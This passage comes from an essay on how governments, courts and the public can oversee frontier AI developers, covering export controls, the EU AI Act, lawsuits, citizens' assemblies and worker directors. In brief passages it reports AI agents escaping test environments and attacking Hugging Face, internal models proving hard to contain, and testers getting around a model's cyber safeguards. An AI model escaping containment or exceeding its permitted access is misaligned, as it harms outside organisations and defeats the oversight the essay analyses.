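| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties for developers above the same revenue threshold | Receive incident reports, write rules and seek fines | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not in force until January 1, 2027 |
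| AI Act (European Union) | A provider fails to meet its duties for a general-purpose model | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | So far, at requests for information |
| Executive Order 14409 (United States) | A developer volunteers a model with advanced cyber capabilities before release | Test the model and help choose early users | None | At voluntary testing |

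### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. The company had recently launched Claude Fable 5, with restricted cyber abilities, and the more powerful Mythos 5. Amazon and five other companies that tested the release found a way around the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model without a licence.

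The letter's restrictions on foreigners took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

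By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers, filters that detect and block certain requests, to stop the techniques Amazon had reported. CyberScoop reported the company's claim that they worked 99.9% of the time, and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had stress-tested the new safeguards. Anthropic expected the classifiers to flag more harmless requests for routine coding and debugging.

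This is the best-documented case of anyone directing the actions of a frontier developer. Anthropic's management had released the models and wanted them to stay available, but officials made it withdraw and change them. No director or trustee at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have done anything comparable. The warning was oddly informal, though. It seems to have come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and none of the laws described above required Amazon to pass it on.

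The order's legal basis was doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, explains that export rules allow Commerce to tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The rule that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

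Another question is what Anthropic exported. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

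Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, in which they train their own model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat handing over the program as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation therefore probably should not make access to a model's answers a deemed export either.

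A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic was evidently willing to sue the government, since it was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate matter. But here it held talks with officials and had its models back within three weeks, when a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. An order of doubtful legality is therefore quite effective, as long as officials are prepared to lift it before a judge rules.

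According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute. It objected mainly to how the government had acted in this case, and thought the order might rest on a "misunderstanding" about the flaws in Fable 5.

### Is the voluntary framework really a licence?

On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to do so, and it had shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

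Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In a repost of the article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the administration approves private companies' releases. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

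In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to "de facto" licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published earlier, on the day of OpenAI's limited release, describes the executive order as a licensing regime in disguise. By October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to his article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

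The timing supports Conner. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but the government had just disabled a competitor's best products. However, nobody has tested what would happen to a company that refused, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, since it delayed its Astra model a couple of months later over the same kind of cyber risk. "Licensing" is also a slightly inaccurate term for this arrangement. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, and developers under the framework are not known to have any of these.

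The lack of an appeal matters most when the government informally asks a developer to delay a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules, and such a request fits that description. If the developer agrees, a judge has no order to strike down, and the customers who wanted the model have nothing obvious to challenge.

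Conner wants the government to keep the power. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. He would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. Such a law would supply the missing links and make it harder for officials to use the power for improper reasons.

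### Europe's first inquiries

The European Commission has moved more slowly and more formally. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first such requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

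Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. The AI Office could not have used its enforcement powers at the time of the attack on Hugging Face because it acquired them afterward, but four months after acquiring them, it was still at the first step of the enforcement process.

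The harder question is whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers say the research exemption exempts such tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

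Both positions are defensible. An exemption for research makes sense if the research stays in the laboratory, and in these cases it did not. But if a leak were enough to end the exemption, a developer would not know whether the law covered a test until the test had gone wrong. The Commission might do better to argue that a developer whose models are already on the European market must assess risks across the company, including in its tests. If a court rejected that too, the Commission could regulate a finished model but not the experiments that led to it.

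### What a fine is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes. California would have to prove roughly 2,000 separate violations to reach $2 billion.

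Even a $2 billion fine would equal only about 0.2% of the roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, that Anthropic disclosed in the same filing. But it would have made the company's $567 million operating loss for the quarter more than four times as large.

Whether a fine changes a decision depends on what the decision is worth and how likely the fine is. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or about $19 million a day. A certain fine of $2 billion would cancel out about 105 days of that extra revenue. If the company thought it had a one in five chance of being fined, the expected fine would cancel out only about 21 days. A company that cared only about money would then risk the fine rather than delay the launch by more than three weeks.

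The example also overstates the EU's power in one respect. The Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so the fine lags behind Anthropic's current revenue, which has multiplied twelvefold in a year. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million.

For this reason, orders are probably a stronger tool than fines. The Commerce Department cut off sales of Anthropic's two best models instead of fining the company. Each further day of suspension cost Anthropic more money, which gave it a reason to fix the problem quickly. The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market could work the same way, and developers should fear it more than the 3% fine unless they expect the Commission never to use it.

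### Asking a judge to stop five developers

Private groups can also ask a court to restrain developers. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Associated Press) that the groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models.

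The plaintiffs allege under California's unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Their evidence includes documented cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) also mentions the spread of biological weapons in its headline.

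A private plaintiff must usually have suffered harm itself. These groups say they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the case may well meet this requirement. The remedy is a much bigger obstacle. A judge would have to decide, without guidance from any statute, what counts as a new model and how safe a model must be before work on it can resume. Courts are more comfortable ordering a company to stop a particular practice, such as testing dangerous agents on a network with a route to the internet.

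The suit has one advantage over anything a board could do, which is that a single order would bind five competitors at once, so none would lose ground to the other four by obeying. It would not bind Microsoft or Nvidia, which also develop frontier models, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Even if the plaintiffs never get their order, they may obtain internal documents through the exchange of evidence before trial, and those could be useful to regulators and legislators.

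### Models that never leave the company

Several of these powers depend on a release or a sale, so they are poorly suited to the most capable systems, which may be kept internal. In the Axios report of November 24 on employees' fears, Mills wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model kept internal can still write code, run experiments and help build its successor. It can also escape, as agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model did before attacking Hugging Face.

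The executive order offers little help here. Government access under the voluntary framework begins up to 30 days before a developer plans to share a model with outside partners, so there is no start date if the developer has no such plan. The EU's position depends on the disputed research exemption. Export controls might cover more of a company's internal activity than either, since giving a foreign employee access to a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology. But they regulate who may use a model based on nationality, so a dangerous experiment run entirely by American citizens would comply.

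Regulation gives developers an uncomfortable incentive to keep powerful models internal. Releasing one brings public reports, duties under European law and a request from the US government to see it first. A company that doesn't release the model avoids most of this and can still use it for its own research. Commercial pressure favors release. Anthropic, for example, has $895 billion of commitments, and models it does not sell bring in no revenue to pay for them. A company could satisfy both pressures by selling its second-best model and keeping its best for internal use.

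SB 53 comes closest to covering the internal use of models, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development and use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but late amendments made the summaries confidential. Employees, but not contractors, have some legal protection if they report a summary they think is misleading. Otherwise the office has to rely on the developer's account, since it has no power to test the model and outside researchers cannot read the summary.

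## How the public can take part directly

Officials and judges act on the public's behalf, but ordinary people can also take part directly in a developer's decisions. Companies have tried milder forms of participation, and reformers have proposed stronger ones. These forms differ most in whether the company must do what the participants decide.

| Form | Who takes part | What they decide | Must the company comply? |
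|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who responds | Nothing; they comment on a draft | No |
| Representative panel or assembly | People selected to resemble the population | Recommendations or principles | Only if a law or contract says so |
| Minority of board seats | Directors chosen by workers or the government | A share of the board's votes | Only if other directors agree |
| Second chamber | Representatives elected by workers | Major strategy and top management, jointly with investors | Yes, if they use their veto |
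| Government share with a veto | Officials | A fixed list of decisions | Yes, for decisions on the list |
| Full public ownership | A government or public body | Anything an owner can decide | Yes |

### Comments on Microsoft's code

Microsoft's AI division opened a consultation on September 14, 2026, with *Humanist AI in practice*, which asked for comments on a draft code of conduct for the models the division builds itself. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes limits that neither users nor the businesses deploying the models could override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, produce malicious deepfakes, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. They must keep their reasoning visible and stay within the task an operator gives them. Any AI agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict.

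Anyone could comment, and open consultations tend to attract people with time, expertise or a commercial interest. Microsoft also had no duty to answer the comments, and people it ignored could only complain. By contrast, when a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally consider the public's comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not.

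The six-week comment period ended in late October. Gibson reports that Microsoft intends to revise the draft and use it to guide model development from 2027, so it is too early to see any effect. Readers will be able to compare the draft with the final code to see what changed, but they will learn why only if Microsoft also publishes the comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

The consultation was about how models should behave, so it left out much of what an overseer would want to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the shutdown rule is right for the machine, but note that it does not settle who holds the switch or who decides to use it. Members of the public could help improve the whole code and still have no say in choosing the "authorised" people.

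### Asking a representative sample

A company can avoid self-selection by choosing participants who resemble the population. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, did this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. A survey company recruited people to match the population in characteristics such as age, income and region, but screened for some familiarity with generative AI.

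The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported.

The scoring method multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in the groups. If 95% of an 800-member group and 30% of a 200-member group agree with a statement, 82% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores about 0.42 and ranks higher, despite having fewer supporters overall. The method therefore protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also leaves out the questions that divide people. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and that it should put individual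 liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups to enter the public constitution.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two sets of principles shared about half of their concepts and values, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics.

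The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle from the experiment on respect for disability rights. It did not adopt the whole public constitution or promise to repeat the exercise. Anthropic's staff, with advice from outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

OpenAI began experimenting in May 2023 with a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions for the time being.

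One of the ten, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants described the values they thought should guide the response and judged which were wiser, rather than voting on answers. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if others did not judge their value the wisest. This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a collective answer on a sensitive subject. But the result was not binding, and people may be less willing to accept a binding decision they disagree with.

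OpenAI's later "collective alignment" work came closer to changing a product. In August 2025 the company reported that more than 1,000 people around the world had compared possible answers from its models and explained their preferences. OpenAI checked these preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes but did not adopt others, such as allowing erotica for adults and political content tailored to individuals.

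It is sensible to be cautious about both requests. Individually tailored political messages could be a powerful tool for manipulation. But the company chose the questions, and it alone decided which public preferences were acceptable, after it had seen them. None of these exercises at Anthropic or OpenAI asked participants whether to train a more capable model, delay a release or let agents run tests with their safeguards switched off.

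### From a survey to an assembly

Most of these participants worked alone at a screen. In a citizens' assembly, people selected partly by lottery also hear from experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations. Meta tried a version of this in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, bringing together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. The forum was much larger than most assemblies, but Meta kept the power to make the final decision.

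Even when a government promises to follow an assembly's proposals, it may not do so. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron of France told the 150 members of a citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". Macron rejected three of their 149 proposals outright, and his government weakened or postponed many others. Members later gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had respected their work.

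Ireland linked deliberation more closely to a decision. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee studied the proposal, and voters approved repeal in a 2018 referendum. The assembly could only recommend, but its work mattered because politicians put the question to a binding vote.

A developer could make a similar commitment by contract. For example, it could agree to get an assembly's consent before letting an AI system act without human approval in a particular field. An assembly could hardly decide urgent questions about a model that is already misbehaving, because recruiting and briefing members takes weeks or months. It is better suited to rules that a company will apply many times, or to limits that engineers have time to prepare for.

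A larger assembly is also more likely to include people from small groups. If 1% of the population has a particular disability, a randomly selected group of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody with it. For a group of 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. Organisers can reserve places for small groups who would be particularly affected, but someone must then decide which groups qualify.

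### Workers on the board

A director elected by workers votes on the same decisions as the other directors. US Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but Congress did not pass it. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, directors elected by workers would have held three seats and needed one more vote for a majority.

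Ferreras would go further by giving workers a separate chamber with a veto. She compares a company governed only by its shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords but no House of Commons. In applying this to AI, she argues that a regulator can require seat belts and limit the number of passengers in a car because its use is known, whereas AI developers keep revising both what their systems can do and what they are for. She concludes that people inside the company should be able to debate those choices each time they arise.

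Ferreras considers whistleblower protection too weak a substitute for a second chamber. A company can offer departing employees generous pay in return for silence, and a warning does not give anyone the power to act on it. Worker cooperatives would also give employees control, but she regards a second chamber as a smaller change for an existing corporation. She also hopes that companies governed this way would cooperate better with elected governments.

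Germany provides the best evidence on what worker directors do, although its system is weaker than hers. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board at most companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half at larger ones. The board appoints and oversees the managers, who run the business.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). A reform in August 1994 abolished the requirement for many newly formed stock corporations but kept it for existing ones. This let the economists compare companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change, which were likely to be similar in other ways. They found that worker directors had no measurable effect on wages and that investment in equipment and buildings went up, contrary to the common fear that investors would withhold money from a company whose workers had a say.

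These results suggest that worker directors neither ruin a company nor transform it. The other directors can outvote them when they hold a third of the seats, and even with half the seats they lose if the investors' chair breaks a tie against them. The study did not examine whether worker directors made products safer for people outside the company, which is the question that matters most for a frontier developer.

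Volkswagen is a useful test because its workers have unusually strong powers. They hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony appoints two of the other directors. A special law requires a two-thirds majority on the board to build or move a factory, so the workers can block either. In 2024 managers considered closing German factories, but after strikes and long negotiations they agreed to cut 35,000 jobs by 2030 instead of closing factories immediately.

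Yet Volkswagen also installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that made them appear cleaner in tests than they were on the road. Workers' representatives and state politicians sat on the supervisory board during the years of cheating, and American regulators made the scandal public only in 2015. Workers had the authority and a strong incentive to save their factories, but most of the people breathing the exhaust did not work for Volkswagen, and directors could not stop a fraud that engineers had hidden.

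A workers' chamber at an AI company would have a similar weakness if its members' interests differed from the public's. The definition of a worker would also matter. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points to content moderators in Nairobi, who look at traumatic material for very little pay. Contractors often employ the people who do such work for AI companies, so if only direct employees could vote, the chamber would represent well-paid engineers and leave out some of the people with the worst experience of building AI.

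Governments can appoint directors to represent the wider public. When the US Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president choose three of the fifteen directors, with the Senate's approval. Like any minority on a board, the three could take part in the board's decisions, but the other twelve could always outvote them.

### A public share or a public developer

A government can buy shares in a company but may get little control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The government received no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 10% stake would cost about $85 billion. Ordinary shares in Anthropic would not let the government outvote the founders or the trust.

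A "golden share" reverses this arrangement. It carries little or no claim on profits but lets its holder veto certain decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of allowing Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share lets the president or a designee block actions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary made clear that the government would use its veto.

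The case shows that one share can change a decision against management's first preference. This kind of share would also be easy to adapt to AI, since Anthropic already has special shares for its founders and its trust. A government's share could cover very large training runs or the use of powerful models inside the company, so unlike several of the regulatory powers, it would apply even to a model the company never planned to release.

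The U.S. Steel share protects factories and jobs, which officials can easily observe. An official with a veto over a training run would instead need to understand the technical evidence and learn about the run early enough to respond. A similar share in an AI developer would also give a few people great power. A president could use it to block a dangerous model, or to punish a company for refusing military work. A law that required written reasons and allowed an appeal to a court would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the veto.

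Full public ownership could mean taking over an existing developer or building a new one. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the US government should build its own AI systems, with public employees and computing facilities, so that it would depend less on a handful of contractors. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland have done something similar on a smaller scale. In September 2025 they released a language model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods.

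A public developer could set its own research priorities and publish evidence that private companies keep secret. It would also train experts who could later work for a regulator. But it would have no authority over private developers, and a government that saw itself in a race with other countries might rush its own engineers. Public ownership removes investors' demand for profit, but it does not automatically give citizens control over the officials in charge.

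### What people want

Polls give some idea of whom the public would trust with these powers. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21% said too far. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and 9% chose speed.

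People can support AI regulation without trusting regulators to do it well. In a separate Pew survey of about 3,600 American adults in spring 2025, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, more people chose independent experts than chose either the government or the companies. These answers fit embedded evaluators or a specialist agency at least as well as they fit a citizens' assembly. None of the questions included a worker director or a public share as an option, so the polls do not show how many people would want either.

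Public priorities also differ from those of many people who work on AI safety. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the group Seismic in which existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, especially in technical roles. A body that accurately represented the public might therefore spend more time on jobs, children and surveillance than on the catastrophes that mission guardians are supposed to prevent. That would be a reason to give the body a clear remit or combine it with other forms of oversight, not to dismiss the public's concerns.

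### Being heard and having power

People outside a company can also put pressure on it without being invited to take part. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies, and that the AI safety community made a mistake by spending years talking mainly to executives and policymakers. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 to demand a halt to the AI race. A company can easily ignore a protest of that size, but not a boycott by major customers or a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

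The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would adopt so many causes that it lost sight of existential risk. He also fears that a badly run campaign would damage experts' credibility and the existing broad but vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. The industry is organising, and Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million.

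Public pressure can force a company to change course, but it is hard to sustain and harder to direct at a specific decision about one model. Formal participation can be more precise if it comes before the decision and has a consequence. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about organisations that record an objection only after they have decided. Such a record shows that someone was heard, but the objection came too late to affect the decision.

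A company that wanted to offer the public more than a hearing could start by naming the decision at stake before a consultation or assembly began, and promising not to act until it had answered the recommendations in writing. Participants would still lack a veto, but the company could not quietly ignore them or ask for their views too late to affect the decision. To give them power, it would have to put that promise in a contract or charter that someone else could enforce, and accept that the public might refuse something it badly wanted to do.

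## Objections to public governance, and the replies

Giving officials or citizens the power to say no to a developer helps only if they would use it well. Critics doubt that they know enough, can act fast enough or can stay independent, and some fear that governments would use the power for the wrong purposes. Company boards should be judged on the same points, because an objection that applies equally to both kinds of oversight is no reason to prefer either.

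### Do officials know enough?

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told NBC in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who can get it right," and he wanted industry to work out the rules first. Ball, who would rather license private regulators, argues more carefully that even researchers do not fully understand how advanced models work, so a regulator would face questions that nobody can yet answer. Ball adds that supervising AI will probably require using AI, that government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and that companies may withhold sensitive information from an agency that could use it against them.

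Schmidt's version of this objection is out of date. Six months after he spoke, Britain founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and the United States soon set up the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Ball himself concedes that, by most accounts, both bodies have hired able experts despite government pay scales.

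Access is now a bigger problem than expertise. Both bodies have tested models mainly because developers let them, and neither can halt a release. They also could not have learned about the security alerts inside OpenAI in May and June 2026 by testing a model. A law could give inspectors a right to see such records, but Ball's worry about trust would remain, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to write less down.

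Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns with the aviation regulator. The regulator generally does not use these reports to punish pilots. An AI agency could similarly keep confidential reports of near misses separate from its enforcement work. But with only a few frontier developers, it would be hard to hide which one had reported.

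Most boards have less technical knowledge than these agencies. Their directors are part-time and have no laboratory of their own. Paul Christiano, at the OpenAI Foundation, is an exception, and he also works for CAISI. Directors have a stronger legal claim to a company's internal information, but that helps only if they know what to ask for.

Ordinary citizens know less than either group. They can still judge which risks are worth taking once experts have explained them, as juries do with medical evidence, but they are poorly equipped to find a flaw in a safety test.

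### Is legislation too slow?

Developers release models much faster than legislatures pass laws. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, five months later. At that pace, a developer would release about 12 new models in the time the European Union took to get from a proposed AI Act to the power to enforce it on general-purpose models:

| Law | Proposed | Final approval | In effect | Total time |
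|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | March 2026, with final amendments | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The European case also shows how a technology can change while legislators are still debating it. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules.

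Ball thinks a law can also become outdated soon after it passes. Several laws and proposals identified powerful models by whether the computing used to train them exceeded a threshold. Then developers found that extra training after the main run could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and some frontier models trained this way fell below the thresholds. This is one reason Ball wants rules to cover whole companies, as California and New York have partly done by basing their heavier duties on a developer's revenue.

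Governments can act quickly even when legislation is slow. An official can use an existing power within days, as the Commerce Department did when it forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A legislature can therefore set general duties once and let an agency fill in the details, as New York has done. But the fastest public actions tend to have the fewest safeguards. The Commerce Department acted without a public hearing, which would have taken much longer.

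Boards should be able to act faster, because directors can meet the same day and delay a product without a statute. In practice they have been fast only when they knew about a problem and wanted to act. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in a single video call, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not known to have done anything in the six weeks between the first sighting of escaped agents and the attack on Hugging Face. The speed objection is therefore a good reason to keep internal oversight for unexpected dangers, but a weaker reason to do without a law, because a general duty to test models or report accidents does not need rewriting every five months.

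### Would companies capture their regulator?

Regulated companies often shape the rules that bind them. Ball argues that this can happen without corruption. In a complicated technical field, officials deal repeatedly with the same company experts, who know more than they do, and get into the habit of deferring to them.

AI companies are trying to influence policy. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The sums for election campaigns are larger. Leading the Future has raised at least $75 million, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding more than one side, which makes complete regulatory capture less likely,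 but companies still pay for much of the debate.

People also move between the companies and the agencies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded that institute as prime minister, later became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. These moves show how hard it is to make a regulator both expert and independent, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. The moves do not prove that anyone favoured a past or future employer. Waiting periods before an official can join a developer would help, but they would make government jobs less attractive to experts.

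A related complaint is that large companies will support rules that only they can afford to follow. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. If so, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1 million in two years, and a rule written for large companies would then cover start-ups. The revenue thresholds in California and New York largely avoid this problem, but they also exempt a research company with no products from the heavier duties, however advanced its models are.

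So far, weak rules look like a greater danger than rules that drive out small competitors. In May 2023 Altman suggested that Congress create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Late amendments cut the maximum fines in California and New York by 90%. Nobody has shown that lobbying caused those cuts, but they are what one would expect if it had. Ball notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

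Capture is a serious risk for a regulator, but it is no reason to prefer a private board, because a company does not need to capture a board that it appointed. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation are more independent than an ordinary board, although Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the company's board. Both bodies deliberate in private, whereas journalists, rivals and voters can at least see legislators' votes, agencies' published rules and lobbying totals.

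### Could a government abuse the power?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence for this fear. The dispute concerned military purchasing rather than safety regulation, but it shows how a government may treat a developer that refuses its demands. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains much of the detailed record.

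American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

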